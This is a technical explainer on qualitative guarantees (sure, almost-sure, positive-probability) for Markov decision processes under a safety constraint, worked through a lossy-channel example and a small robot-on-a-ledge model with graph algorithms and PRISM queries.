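# Sure, almost-sure and positive-probability guarantees under a safety constraint

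## What it means to promise a goal always, with probability one, or possibly

A qualitative guarantee states whether a controller in a random environment will meet its goal on every possible course of events, with probability one, or with some probability above zero. The controller, which may be the software of a robot, a vehicle or a communication protocol, picks actions, and chance partly determines what follows. Such guarantees belong to formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems from mathematical models. They are attractive because they give a yes-or-no answer before the system runs, and because in finite models that answer depends on which outcomes are possible and hardly ever on their exact probabilities, which are often known only roughly.

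Most controllers also work under a safety constraint, such as that a robot must not fall off a ledge or a vehicle must not run out of charge. The constraint affects the three guarantees differently. The weakest, reaching the goal with positive probability, can then mean two things that are easy to confuse, and one of them offers very little safety.

### The model and its probabilities

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each state *s* and action *a*, a probability distribution over next states. In each round the controller picks an action *a* in the current state *s*, and the system moves to state *t* with probability P(*s*, *a*, *t*). A run is an infinite sequence *s*₀ *a*₀ *s*₁ *a*₁ *s*₂ … in which every transition has positive probability, and a history is a finite initial piece of a run that ends in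 a state. A system that finishes its task stays in its last state, so its run is still infinite. If every state has only one action, the controller has no choices to make, and the MDP is usually called a Markov chain.

A strategy is a rule for choosing the next action, possibly at random, based on the history so far. "Retry three times, then give up" is a strategy that needs memory, because the controller has to count the retries. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state. Once the strategy is fixed, only chance determines which of the runs it allows will occur.

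Assigning probabilities to infinite runs takes some care. A single infinite run usually has probability zero, so adding up probabilities run by run leads nowhere. The construction starts from histories instead. The probability that a run begins with the history *s*₀ *a*₀ *s*₁ … *s*ₙ is the product

P(*s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁) × P(*s*₁, *a*₁, *s*₂) × … × P(*s*ₙ₋₁, *a*ₙ₋₁, *s*ₙ),

with one further factor for every action that the strategy picked by a coin toss. Chatterjee and Henzinger, in *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games*, call the set of all runs with a common beginning a cone. The probabilities of the cones extend in exactly one way to a probability measure on every set of runs that one can build from cones by complements and countable unions, and that covers all the goals below.

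*Probabilistic Model Checking*, a lecture course by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, illustrates the construction with a process that tries to send a message. With probability 0.98 it succeeds, with probability 0.01 the channel is not ready and the process waits a step, and with probability 0.01 the sending fails and the process restarts. The event that the process succeeds without a single failure splits into separate cones for success at once, after one wait, after two waits, and so on. Their probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 × 0.98, 0.01² × 0.98 and so on, which sum to 98/99.

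### Goals, and how strongly a strategy can meet them

A goal is the set of runs that count as successful. A safety goal contains the runs that never enter a bad state. A reachability goal contains the runs that visit a target state at least once. A Büchi goal, named after the logician Richard Büchi, contains the runs that visit the target infinitely often. It suits tasks without an end, such as patrolling a building. A run breaks a safety goal exactly when it reaches a bad state, so safety and reachability are complements, as Gaba (2026) points out in *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*.

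From a given starting state, a strategy meets a goal *surely* when every run it allows satisfies the goal, including runs of probability zero. It meets the goal *almost surely* when the probability of satisfying it is one, and *with positive probability* when that probability is greater than zero. A guarantee is available from a state when some strategy achieves it starting there.

Whether a sure promise holds depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on their probabilities. Gaba therefore treats the question as a game in which an adversary chooses the outcome of every random step. If the controller wins against this adversary, it wins on every run.

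*Limit-sure* success lies between the almost-sure and the positive-probability promise. A goal can be achieved limit-surely when, for every ε > 0, some strategy, which may depend on ε, succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε. For reachability in an MDP, this coincides with almost-sure success, as Doyen, Massart and Shirmohammadi note in *Limit Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes* (2013). The two differ only in richer settings, such as games against an opponent who moves simultaneously.

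### Resending a message over a lossy channel

The difference between "surely" and "almost surely" is easy to see in a small protocol that *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Pranger, 2024) uses to introduce the subject. A sender transmits a message over a channel that loses it with probability 1/10 and delivers it with probability 9/10. After a loss, the sender transmits again. Each state has only one action, so there is only one strategy to examine.

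The sender does not surely deliver the message, because the model contains the run *try, lost, try, lost, …*, in which the channel drops every transmission. This run is possible because each of its steps has positive probability.

The message is nevertheless delivered with probability one. The first *n* transmissions all fail with probability 10⁻ⁿ, so the message arrives within *n* transmissions with probability 1 − 10⁻ⁿ, which tends to one as *n* grows. The run in which every transmission fails lies inside the cone of "*n* losses in a row" for every *n*, so its probability is at most 10⁻ⁿ for every *n* and is therefore zero. An equation gives the same result. Let *x* be the probability of eventual delivery from the state *try*. The transmission either succeeds, with probability 9/10, or returns the sender to *try*, so *x* = 9/10 + *x*/10, whose only solution is *x* = 1.

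In Pranger's version, the sender starts a new message after each delivery, and the Büchi goal of delivering infinitely often also holds almost surely. This is because each message has probability zero of never being delivered, and a union of countably many events of probability zero also has probability zero.

The sure promise is worth keeping for two reasons, even though an almost-sure promise fails only with probability zero. The first is that a sure promise of reaching a target comes with a deadline. Suppose every run that a strategy allows reaches the target, and consider the tree of histories that have not reached it yet. Each history has finitely many one-step continuations, so if the tree were infinite, König's lemma would give an infinite branch, which would be an allowed run that never reaches the target. The tree is therefore finite, and its depth bounds the time to success on every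 run. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman state the same contrast in *Concurrent Reachability Games* for a more general setting, where sure reachability bounds the time to the target and almost-sure reachability bounds only the expected time. The sender above needs 10/9 transmissions on average, but no fixed number of transmissions is certain to be enough.

The other reason is that the almost-sure promise relies on the model being right that losses are random. If someone is jamming the channel, or a cable has broken, the endless run of losses may occur.

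Errors in the numbers do less harm. If the loss probability is 999/1000 instead of 1/10, delivery still has probability one, though the average number of transmissions rises to 1000. Delivery is no longer almost sure if the chance of success falls fast enough from one transmission to the next. For example, if the *k*-th transmission succeeded with probability 2⁻ᵏ, the probability that the message is never delivered would be (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)… ≈ 0.29. This cannot happen under a memoryless strategy in a finite MDP, because only finitely many different probabilities occur, so the positive ones cannot get arbitrarily small.

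### Adding a safety constraint

Designers rarely want equally strong guarantees for every requirement. *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) describes *sure* as the usual choice for critical requirements and *almost sure* as the usual choice for good performance in a random environment. Blahoudek, Novotný and colleagues (2021) built this division into their definitions in *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints*. Their safety constraint requires that an agent never exhaust a resource such as battery charge, but the definitions work just as well for avoiding a set of bad states. A run is safe if it satisfies the constraint forever. A constrained goal contains only safe runs. Constrained reachability is the set of safe runs that visit the target, and constrained Büchi is the set of safe runs that visit it infinitely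 often. They then distinguish three relations between a strategy and a constrained goal.

- The strategy satisfies the goal *surely* if every run it allows belongs to the goal, and so is both safe and successful.
- It satisfies the goal *safely almost surely* if every run it allows is safe and the goal has probability one.
- It satisfies the goal *safely with positive probability* if every run it allows is safe and the goal has probability greater than zero.

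In all three the constraint holds on every run, without exception. Only the demand on the target weakens.

Each relation implies the next. If every allowed run belongs to the goal, then every allowed run is safe, because the goal contains only safe runs. The goal also has probability one, because the allowed runs together have probability one. A goal with probability one has probability greater than zero.

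Neither implication reverses. The resending channel has no bad states, so all its runs are safe, and it delivers the message with probability one but not on every run. Hence "safely almost surely" does not imply "surely". Now suppose the sender gives up after the first loss and stays silent from then on. The silent state is not a bad state, so all runs are still safe, but the message arrives with probability only 9/10. Hence "safely with positive probability" does not imply "safely almost surely". The controller has no choices in either model, so no other strategy could achieve the stronger guarantee.

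The gap between "surely" and "safely almost surely" remains when the constraint actually restricts the agent. Blahoudek and colleagues describe an agent that can reach its target only through an action with two equally likely outcomes, one of which leads away from the target. A strategy that always recharges in time can safely repeat the attempt forever, and it reaches the target with probability one. If an adversary picked the outcome, the agent would get the wrong one every time, so no strategy could guarantee reaching the target.

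### Why safety alone does not have this gap

For a pure safety goal, "surely" and "almost surely" are equivalent. Doyen and colleagues cite this as a known fact about MDPs, and *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* (2011) states it for games in which the controller also has imperfect sensors and an opponent. The proof is short and depends only on how the probability measure assigns probabilities to histories.

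A strategy is surely safe if and only if it is almost surely safe. Sure safety immediately implies almost-sure safety. For the converse, if an almost surely safe strategy allowed an unsafe run, that run would enter a bad state after some finite number *n* of steps. The probability of the history up to that point is a product of finitely many factors, which are the *n* transition probabilities and the probabilities of any random choices the strategy makes. Each factor is positive because the strategy allows the run, so the product is positive. Every run that begins with this history is unsafe, so the unsafe runs have positive total probability, which contradicts almost-sure safety.

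The argument applies to any violation that can be detected after finitely many steps and cannot be undone, even if the violation is not a particular kind of state. Running out of charge and missing a deadline are both such violations. "Reach the target within *k* steps" therefore holds surely whenever it holds almost surely.

For plain reachability, the sure and almost-sure guarantees can differ. No finite part of a run shows that it will never reach the target, because even after a thousand lost transmissions the next may still get through. A failing run therefore involves infinitely many steps, and the product of their positive probabilities can be zero, as 1/10 × 1/10 × … is. *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Graf, Lin and Majumdar, 2026) uses the corresponding duality that almost-sure reachability fails exactly when the run avoids the target forever with positive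 probability, so the existence of an avoiding run is not enough.

The proof also shows that if a strategy allows even one run that visits a given set of states, it visits that set with positive probability. So for reachability alone, some run reaches the target exactly when the strategy reaches it with positive probability.

### Two readings of a constrained goal

A requirement such as "reach the target while staying safe" can mean two things. On the strict reading, every run must be safe, and the promise about the target is an additional requirement. On the joint reading, the promise is about the probability that a run is both safe and successful. For a positive-probability promise, the strict reading requires that every run is safe and that some run reaches the target. The joint reading requires only a positive probability that a run both stays safe and reaches the target, whatever happens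 on the other runs.

For almost-sure promises the choice makes no difference, because the same strategies qualify either way. If every allowed run is safe and the target condition has probability one, then "safe and successful" also has probability one, because requiring safety excludes no allowed run. Conversely, if "safe and successful" has probability one, then safety and the target condition each have probability one, since each is at least as probable as the two together. By the proof above, safety then holds on every allowed run. This argument works for any target condition, so the result covers Büchi goals as well as reachability. The separate clause about safe runs in the definition of "safely almost surely" is therefore redundant.

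Positive-probability promises need that clause. The strict reading still implies the joint one, because if every run is safe, the runs that reach the target are safe too. The converse fails in another variant of the channel, where the sender may wait or transmit. Waiting changes nothing. Transmitting delivers the message with probability 9/10 and jams a shared line with probability 1/10, and the safety constraint forbids jamming. A sender that transmits is safe and successful with probability 9/10, which satisfies the joint reading. No strategy satisfies the strict reading, because a sender that never transmits is safe but delivers nothing, and any strategy that allows a transmission also allows a run that jams the line.

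| What follows a loss | Surely | Safely almost surely | Safely with positive probability | Joint reading, positive probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sender tries again | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The sender gives up | no | no | yes | yes |
| The line jams | no | no | no | yes |

The joint reading is thus weaker than any of the three relations of Blahoudek and colleagues. As a safety requirement it rules out almost nothing, since it would still hold if transmitting jammed the line 999 times in 1000.

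The joint reading is still useful because it corresponds to a natural quantitative question. Pranger lists the probability of reaching a destination without ever entering an unsafe area as a typical example. If the answer is one, the two readings agree and the controller is safe on every run. If it is 9/10, we can't tell from the number what happens in the remaining tenth. The sender that gives up and the sender that jams the line both score 9/10, but only the one that jams the line does damage.

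In the joint reading, "some run" can also differ from "with positive probability". Suppose the message has arrived, but from then on the line jams with probability 1/2 in every round. There is a run on which the message arrives and the line never jams, but its probability is zero because the line would have to stay clear for ever. Berthon, Guha and Raskin (2020), in *Mixing Probabilistic and non-Probabilistic Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore treat "there is a run" and "with non-zero probability" as separate requirements. The two coincide if the constraint applies only until the target is reached, because a finite history is then enough to show that the promise is met. They also coincide for reachability under the strict reading, because every run is safe for ever and only one finite history has to end in the target.

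## A robot on a ledge: computing the three promises in a small model

This constructed example is an MDP with eight states, small enough to work out every promise by hand. A robot stands on a ledge and should reach a charging dock, *g*. It can also end up in a niche, *h*, which is safe but has no way out, or fall off the ledge, which is the bad state *x*. These three states are absorbing: the only action in each leads back to the same state. The robot starts in one of the other five.

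| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | *walk* | *g* |
| *b* | *try* | *g* with probability 1/2, *b* with 1/2 |
| *c* | *gamble* | *g* with probability 1/2, *h* with 1/2 |
| *d* | *leap* | *g* with probability 9/10, *x* with 1/10 |
| *d* | *stay* | *d* |
| *e* | *short* | *g* with probability 3/4, *h* with 1/4 |
| *e* | *long* | *b* |

The safety constraint is that no run ever enters *x*. Let Post(*s*, *a*) be the set of states that follow *s* with positive probability under action *a*. For example, Post(*b*, *try*) = {*g*, *b*}.

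### Removing the unsafe actions

The computation first finds the safe region, the set of states from which some strategy surely avoids *x* forever. It starts with every state that is not bad and removes those where no action is certain to keep the robot inside the set.

```
SAFE REGION
W := all states that are not bad
repeat
    call an action a of a state s in W allowed if Post(s, a) ⊆ W
    remove from W every state that has no allowed action
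until W no longer changes
return W and the allowed actions
```

On the ledge, *W* starts as {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, *g*, *h*}. The action *leap* is not allowed because it can lead to *x*, but state *d* remains in *W* because *stay* is allowed there. No other action can lead to *x*, so the loop stops at once, having removed only the state *x* and the action *leap*. If *d* had no *stay*, the loop would also remove *d*, and then every action that might lead to *d*. The actions *gamble* and *short* remain allowed. They may put the robot in the niche, from which it cannot reach the dock, but this does not violate the constraint.

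Pruning loses no safe strategy. A strategy that uses only allowed actions never leaves *W*, so it is surely safe. Conversely, suppose the loop removed a state *s* in round *i*. Every action of *s* has a possible outcome that is bad or that the loop removed earlier. Whatever the controller does, the robot therefore has a positive probability of reaching a bad state from *s* within *i* steps. So a strategy that ever risks leaving *W* is not surely safe.

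The strategies of the pruned model are therefore exactly the surely safe strategies of the original model, so each promise about the dock under the safety constraint becomes a reachability question in the pruned model. This reduction works because every violation can be detected from a finite history. Deleting actions is not enough for requirements such as "recharge infinitely often".

### Reaching the dock surely

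The sure attractor of a target set *T* contains the states from which the controller can force a visit to *T* regardless of how the random transitions turn out. The computation works backwards from *T*.

```
SURE ATTRACTOR of T
R := T
repeat
    add to R every state s that has an allowed action a
        with Post(s, a) ⊆ R
until R no longer changes
return R
```

With *T* = {*g*}, the first round adds *a*, because *walk* leads only to *g*. It does not add *b*, because *try* may lead back to *b*, which is not in *R*. It also leaves out *c* and *e*, because *gamble* and *short* may lead to *h*, and *long* leads to *b*. The second round adds nothing, so the answer is {*g*, *a*}.

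The loop starts from a small set so that it leaves out *b*. The set {*g*, *a*, *b*} also satisfies the condition that each of its states is in *T* or has an action with all outcomes in the set, but *b* qualifies only because *b* is already there. This circular justification corresponds to the run on which every attempt fails. The loop computes the smallest set that satisfies the condition, its *least fixed point*. The safe region is a *greatest fixed point*, the largest set that satisfies its condition, because circular justification is sound for safety. For example, the robot can avoid falling by standing at *d* for ever.

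The round in which a state enters the attractor also bounds the number of steps needed to reach *T* from that state. The controller can always pick the action that brought its current state into the attractor, which moves it to a state from an earlier round and requires no memory. In a model with *n* states, it therefore reaches *T* in at most *n* − 1 steps. *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* defines the attractor in the same way for games that also have an opponent, and the memoryless strategy and a bound of one round per vertex still hold there.

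### Reaching the dock with positive probability

The positive attractor uses the same condition, except that at least one outcome of the action must lie in *R*, rather than every outcome.

```
POSITIVE ATTRACTOR of T
R := T
repeat
    add to R every state s that has an allowed action a
        with Post(s, a) ∩ R ≠ ∅
until R no longer changes
return R
```

The first round adds *a*, *b*, *c* and *e*, since each has an allowed action that may lead directly to *g*. The only remaining action in *d* is *stay*, and *h* has no way out, so the answer is {*g*, *a*, *b*, *c*, *e*}. This is an ordinary backward graph search, and every state it finds has a path to *g* with at most *n* − 1 steps. All strategies in the pruned model are safe, so following that path gives the strict positive-probability promise of the previous section.

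### Reaching the dock almost surely

Neither attractor gives the almost-sure answer, because the sure attractor leaves out *b*, where the robot can retry until it succeeds, and the positive attractor includes *c*, where it gets only one attempt. The robot can still reach the dock after a failed *try*, but not after a failed *gamble*. The algorithm therefore searches for a set of states that the robot never has to leave and in which *g* always remains reachable.

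```
ALMOST-SURE REACHABILITY of T
W := safe region
repeat
    V := W
    R := T ∩ W
    repeat
        add to R every state s in W that has an allowed action a
            with Post(s, a) ⊆ W and Post(s, a) ∩ R ≠ ∅
    until R no longer changes
    W := R
until W = V
return W
```

The inner loop computes a positive attractor using only actions that cannot leave *W*. The outer loop then shrinks *W* to the states the inner loop found, which may rule out more actions. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2011) gives the same nested loop for finding states whose maximum reachability probability is one, but without a safety constraint and starting from the set of all states.

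On the ledge, the first pass starts with the seven safe states. The inner loop collects *g*, then *a*, *b*, *c* and *e*, so *d* and *h* drop out. In the second pass, *gamble* and *short* are unusable because *h* has left *W*. Without *gamble*, *c* drops out, but *e* still enters *R* through *long*, one round after *b*. The third pass changes nothing, so the answer is {*g*, *a*, *b*, *e*}.

The passes also produce the strategy. In *e* the controller must take *long* to keep the almost-sure promise, although *short* gives an immediate chance of 3/4. Either action would keep the positive-probability promise.

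The loop never discards a state by mistake. Suppose that every state removed so far lacks an almost-sure strategy. An almost-sure strategy from a remaining state can't take an action that might lead to a removed state, because the run would then fail with positive probability. It can therefore use only actions that are certain to stay inside *W*. If no path of such actions leads from the state to the target, the strategy can't reach the target, so the loop is right to remove the state. The bridging lemma below shows separately that the final set is not too large.

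### The answers side by side

The last column shows the highest probability of reaching the dock if the safety constraint is dropped.

| Start | Surely | Almost surely | With positive probability | Highest probability without the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| *b* | no | yes | yes | 1 |
| *e* | no | yes | yes | 1 |
| *c* | no | no | yes | 1/2 |
| *d* | no | no | no | 9/10 |

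The robot is much more likely to reach the dock from *d* than from *c*, but the controller can promise less from *d*. From *c* the robot can gamble without risking a fall. From *d* its only way to the dock is *leap*, so once safety is required, the controller can make none of the three promises. Waiting before the leap does not help, nor does leaping with a tiny probability in each round. On average, nine out of ten leaps end at the dock and one ends in a fall, so a strategy that reaches *g* from *d* with probability *q* falls with probability *q*/9 and is safe only if *q* = 0.

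In this model the constraint changes only the positive-probability set, which would include *d* without it. The sure and almost-sure sets are the same either way, because *x* is a dead end and a strategy that reaches the dock with probability one can never risk entering it. If *x* led back to *d* instead, the constraint would also change the almost-sure set. Without the constraint, the robot could reach the dock almost surely by leaping repeatedly. With it, *leap* would still be forbidden, and the robot could keep none of the three promises from *d*.

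### Why staying within reach is enough

The bridging lemma links reachability in a graph to almost-sure reachability. Let *C* be a set of safe states, and for each state in *C*, select some actions whose outcomes all lie in *C*. If every state in *C* has a path of selected actions to the target, then some memoryless strategy stays in *C* on every run and reaches the target almost surely.

To prove this, let the distance of a state be the number of steps on its shortest such path, and let *n* be the number of states in *C*. The distance is at most *n* − 1. In each state the controller takes the first action of a shortest path, and at least one outcome of this action reduces the distance by one. Let *p* be the smallest positive transition probability among the selected actions. This outcome then occurs with probability at least *p*. Therefore, from any state of *C*, the robot reaches the target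 within the next *n* steps with probability at least *p*ⁿ.

If it does not get there, it is still in *C*, because no selected action can leave *C*. The same bound then applies to the next *n* steps, and to every later block of *n* steps. The probability that the robot has not reached the target after *kn* steps is thus at most

(1 − *p*ⁿ)ᵏ,

which tends to zero as *k* grows. The set {*a*, *b*, *e*, *g*} satisfies the conditions of the lemma, and so does any set the nested loop returns if the target states are absorbing. If they are not, the controller uses the lemma up to its first visit to the target and takes any allowed actions from then on.

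Both conditions are necessary. The set {*c*, *g*} contains a path from each state to the dock, but *gamble* can take the robot out of the set, and the robot fails half the time. The robot can't leave the set {*d*, *g*} with the action *stay*, but the set contains no path from *d* to *g*.

For the set {*a*, *b*, *e*, *g*}, *n* is 4 and *p* is 1/2, since *try* is the only selected action with a random outcome. The lemma bounds the probability of failure after 4*k* steps by (15/16)ᵏ. The true value from *b* is (1/16)ᵏ, so the bound is very loose. Using the whole model's eight states and smallest probability of 1/10 would make it looser still, even though the 1/10 belongs to an action the robot never takes.

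### How long each promise takes

For *a*, the sure attractor gives a deadline of one step. The almost-sure promise has no deadline, but the lemma bounds the expected time. The probability that the robot fails *k* blocks of *n* steps and begins another is at most (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᵏ. Summing *n*(1 − *p*ⁿ)ᵏ over all *k* shows that the expected time is at most *n*/*p*ⁿ steps. For the ledge, this bound is 64 steps, while the true averages are 2 steps from *b* and 3 from *e*.

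In other models, the average number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of states. For example, a robot might climb twenty holds, where each attempt to reach the next hold succeeds with probability 1/2 and each failure sends it back to the bottom. It reaches the top almost surely, because the top stays reachable from every state. But it needs twenty successes in a row, which takes 2²¹ − 2 attempts on average, or about 2.1 million. The almost-sure algorithm returns the same yes for this climb as for state *b*.

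The positive-probability promise guarantees only that there is a path to the target with at most *n* − 1 steps and a probability of at least *p*ⁿ⁻¹, where *p* is now the smallest probability in the pruned model. If the run leaves that path, the promise guarantees nothing further. From *c*, the robot either reaches the target in one step or never reaches it.

A deadline can reverse the choice between two actions. From *e*, *short* reaches the dock with probability 3/4, however many steps are allowed. The action *long* uses one step and leaves *k* − 1 attempts, so it succeeds within *k* steps with probability 1 − 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾. That is 0 for one step, 1/2 for two, 3/4 for three and 7/8 for four. A robot with fewer than three steps left should take *short*, and one with more than three should take *long*. The almost-sure algorithm always selects *long* because it does not take time into account.

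### Which transitions are possible, and how likely they are

All four algorithms use the model only through Post. Two models with the same states, actions and possible outcomes therefore have the same safe region and the same three answers, whatever their probabilities. As with the lossy channel, *b* stays in the almost-sure set however rarely an attempt succeeds. Even if *gamble* failed only once in a million attempts, *c* would still be outside that set. The probabilities do affect quantities such as the expected time from *b* and the success probability from *c*.

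Hart, Sharir and Pnueli (1983), in *Termination of Probabilistic Concurrent Programs*, noted as an interesting feature that their proof method depends on which transitions are possible and not on their probabilities. Chatterjee, Joglekar and colleagues (2011), in *Symbolic Algorithms for Qualitative Analysis of Markov Decision Processes with Büchi Objectives*, give this as a practical reason for asking yes-or-no questions, since the answers stay correct despite errors in the estimated probabilities. They add that a designer who would accept a success probability below one would struggle to choose the right figure, because the model is already simplified.

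Whether *some* strategy achieves the promise does not depend on the exact values of the nonzero probabilities. The same is true of whether a fixed strategy with finite memory achieves it, because such a strategy turns the MDP into a finite Markov chain whose graph stays the same when those values change. For a fixed strategy with unlimited memory, the exact values can matter. Suppose the robot repeatedly tosses a coin and walks to the dock only once heads lead tails by one. With a fair coin, it eventually walks to the dock with probability one. If heads come up with probability 1/3, it does so with probability only 1/2. In both cases, walking to the dock at once is a better strategy.

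The answers depend on which transitions the model includes, but not on their exact probabilities. If the chance of falling during *leap* were exactly zero, *d* would move from no promise to the sure promise, but with a chance of one in a billion it would still have none. A modeller who rounds very small probabilities to zero may therefore obtain a guarantee that the real robot does not have. If the modeller instead includes every conceivable accident, hardly any action is allowed and the safe region may be empty.

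### Running times

Let *n* be the number of states and *m* the number of possible transitions. Computing either attractor takes time proportional to *m*, because a program can process each transition only once by counting, for each action, how many of its outcomes are not yet in *R*. *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (2018) credits this result to Beeri in 1980 and Immerman in 1981. Computing the safe region also takes linear time, as Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues (2019) note in *Model and Objective Separation with Conditional Lower Bounds*.

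The nested loop is slower because each pass takes up to *m* steps and may remove only one state, so the total can reach *n* × *m*. One example is a row of states numbered 1 to *k*, where the only action in state *i* leads to the dock or to state *i* − 1, and state 0 is a dead end. The first pass removes state 0, the second removes state 1, and so on.

One remedy is to remove all these states together. For a set *U* of hopeless states, the *random attractor* contains every state from which the robot enters *U* with positive probability whatever the controller does. It is built like the sure attractor, but with chance in place of the controller, so a state joins if each of its actions has an outcome in the set. In the row of states, the random attractor of state 0 is the whole row. On the pruned ledge, only *d* and *h* have no path to *g*, and their random attractor adds *c*. State *e* does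 not join, because *long* avoids all three. Removing the attractor leaves the correct answer, {*a*, *b*, *e*, *g*}, after one pass.

In general, one removal is not enough, because deleting actions may cut off a remaining state's only path to the target. The fastest methods avoid repeated removals by first finding the *end components* of the MDP. An end component is a set of states, with some of their actions, in which the robot can stay for ever and travel from any state to any other. On the pruned ledge, the end components are {*g*}, {*h*} and {*d*} with the action *stay*. State *b* does not form one, since *try* may leave it. By the bridging lemma, every state in an end component can reach every other almost surely, so all its states have the same answer.

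The algorithm in *Symbolic Time and Space Tradeoffs for Probabilistic Verification* (2021) therefore merges each maximal end component, one not contained in any larger end component, into a single state. It then removes the states without a path to the target, together with their random attractor. One pass is now enough, because to avoid the target forever with positive probability, the robot would have to settle in an end component, and none is left outside the target after the merging and removal.

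Finding the end components takes most of the running time, and the rest is linear. Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues bound the time for this step by the smaller of *n*² and *m*^1.5. *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (2019) reduced the time for this step, and therefore for almost-sure reachability, to nearly linear. This bound is on the expected running time, because the algorithm is randomized, and it omits logarithmic factors. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) gives the same bound.

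Large models often have too many states to list in memory. Symbolic algorithms instead represent whole sets of states compactly as binary decision diagrams, and their efficiency is usually measured by the number of operations on these sets. For Büchi goals, which include reachability when the target is absorbing, Chatterjee, Joglekar and colleagues reduced this number from order *n*² to order *n*√*m*.

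These figures are for a single target set. Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues report that the problem becomes PSPACE-complete if the robot must almost surely visit several places, in any order, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for such problems. The controller has to remember which places it has already visited, and the number of combinations doubles with each new place. Adding a safety constraint takes much less computation, because pruning runs in linear time and doesn't require the controller to remember anything.

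### Where the algorithms came from

The researchers who first studied these questions wanted to verify randomised programs, not design controllers. In these programs, several processes run at once and toss coins, and a scheduler decides which process moves next. Nobody controls the scheduler, so the program has to work for every possible schedule. For finite state spaces, Hart and colleagues found necessary and sufficient conditions for such processes to converge almost surely to a set of goal states under every fair schedule, roughly one in which every process keeps getting turns. A computer can check these conditions.

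Asking whether every strategy succeeds can give a different answer from asking whether some strategy does. On the pruned ledge, every strategy reaches the dock almost surely from *a* and *b*, where the robot has no choice. From *e*, only some strategies do, because others take *short*. The two questions are still closely related, since a program meets its specification almost surely under every schedule exactly when no schedule violates it with positive probability. A verifier can therefore search for a bad schedule the way a designer searches for a good controller.

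*Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs* (Vardi, 1985) covers specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "every request is eventually answered". Its model, the concurrent Markov chain, is essentially an MDP, with some states in which the scheduler chooses and others in which chance does. According to *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, 1995), Vardi's general method took time triply exponential in the length of the specification. Vardi's paper also proposed a shortcut to reduce this to doubly exponential time, but Vardi later found an error in it.

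Courcoubetis and Yannakakis gave an algorithm for programs with a scheduler that takes time doubly exponential in the size of the specification and quadratic in the size of the program. They also proved that the double exponential is unavoidable in general. The long running time comes from translating the logic into an automaton. For a specification as simple as "reach *g*", the graph algorithms above are enough.

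For programs without a scheduler, whose models are plain Markov chains, they gave a linear-time procedure for requirements that some condition holds until the run reaches a target, such as "stay safe until the dock". The procedure first divides the undecided states into strongly connected components, groups in which every state can reach every other. It handles each component after classifying all the states its exits lead to. A component has probability zero if it has no exits or if all of them lead to states with probability zero. It has probability one if it has exits and all of them lead to states with probability one. Otherwise, its probability is strictly between zero and one. With the robot committed to *long* in *e*, states *b* and *e* have probability one, while *c*, with one exit to the dock and one to the niche, has a probability in between.

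Their treatment of schedulers contains the idea of an end component. They proved that some scheduler can visit a set of accepting states infinitely often with positive probability exactly when the run can reach an accepting state inside a suitable set *D*. This set must be strongly connected, contain at least one transition, and have no random transition leaving it. In the proof, the scheduler follows a tree of paths inside *D* that all lead back to the accepting state. By the block argument from the bridging lemma, the run returns there infinitely often with probability one.

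Luca de Alfaro's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (1997), named end components and made them a standard tool. Forejt and colleagues cite it for algorithms that detect end components and for the details of computing the states with probability zero and one.

### How PRISM and Storm do the check

PRISM, a widely used program for building and checking probabilistic models, and Storm, a newer one, normally run graph algorithms of this kind before they calculate any probabilities. Forejt and colleagues, three of whom are on the PRISM team, explain that the numerical methods often need to know which states have probability zero, and that finding the states with probability zero or one first saves time and reduces rounding errors.

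State *d* on the pruned ledge shows why the zeros matter. The usual equations set a state's value to the best average value among its actions. Only *stay* is available in *d*, so its equation is *x* = *x*, which every number solves. The correct value is the smallest solution, zero, and the graph step supplies it directly.

States with a value of exactly 1 are hard to identify numerically. Value iteration, the simplest numerical method, starts with 1 for the target and 0 for all other states, then applies the equations repeatedly until the values hardly change. For *b* it produces 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, without ever reaching 1. If *try* succeeded with probability only 1/1000, and the program stopped once the values changed by less than one millionth, it would return 0.999 after about 6,900 rounds, an error a thousand times as large as the threshold. Forejt and colleagues warn that the usual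 stopping test does not guarantee an accuracy equal to its threshold. Rounding can also turn a value below 1 into 1, since ordinary floating-point arithmetic stores 1 − 10⁻²⁰ as exactly 1. The graph algorithm gives the correct answer in both cases.

In an example from the tutorial by Forejt and colleagues, a controller can retry a task, but the highest achievable probability of success is still below one. A cautious procedure succeeds with probability 0.3, restarts with probability 0.6 and fails permanently with probability 0.1. A risky procedure succeeds or fails permanently with probability 1/2 each. The nested loop excludes both procedures from the almost-sure set because each can end in permanent failure. The best strategy is to repeat the cautious procedure, which eventually succeeds with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, so a ten per cent risk of permanent failure in each attempt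 becomes twenty-five per cent over all attempts. Value iteration with a threshold of 0.001 stopped at about 0.748.

Users still have to choose the query that matches the promise they want. In PRISM, `Pmax=? [ !"x" U "g" ]` gives the highest probability of reaching *g* without entering *x* first. On the original ledge the result from *d* is 0.9, which is the joint reading. To get the strict reading, the user can delete *leap* from the model before running the query, which then returns 0. A multi-objective query can do the same without changing the model, by maximising the probability of reaching *g* among the strategies that avoid *x* with probability one. The query `P>=1 [ F "g" ]` is true only if every strategy reaches *g* with probability one, so it is false from *e* even though a suitable controller exists.

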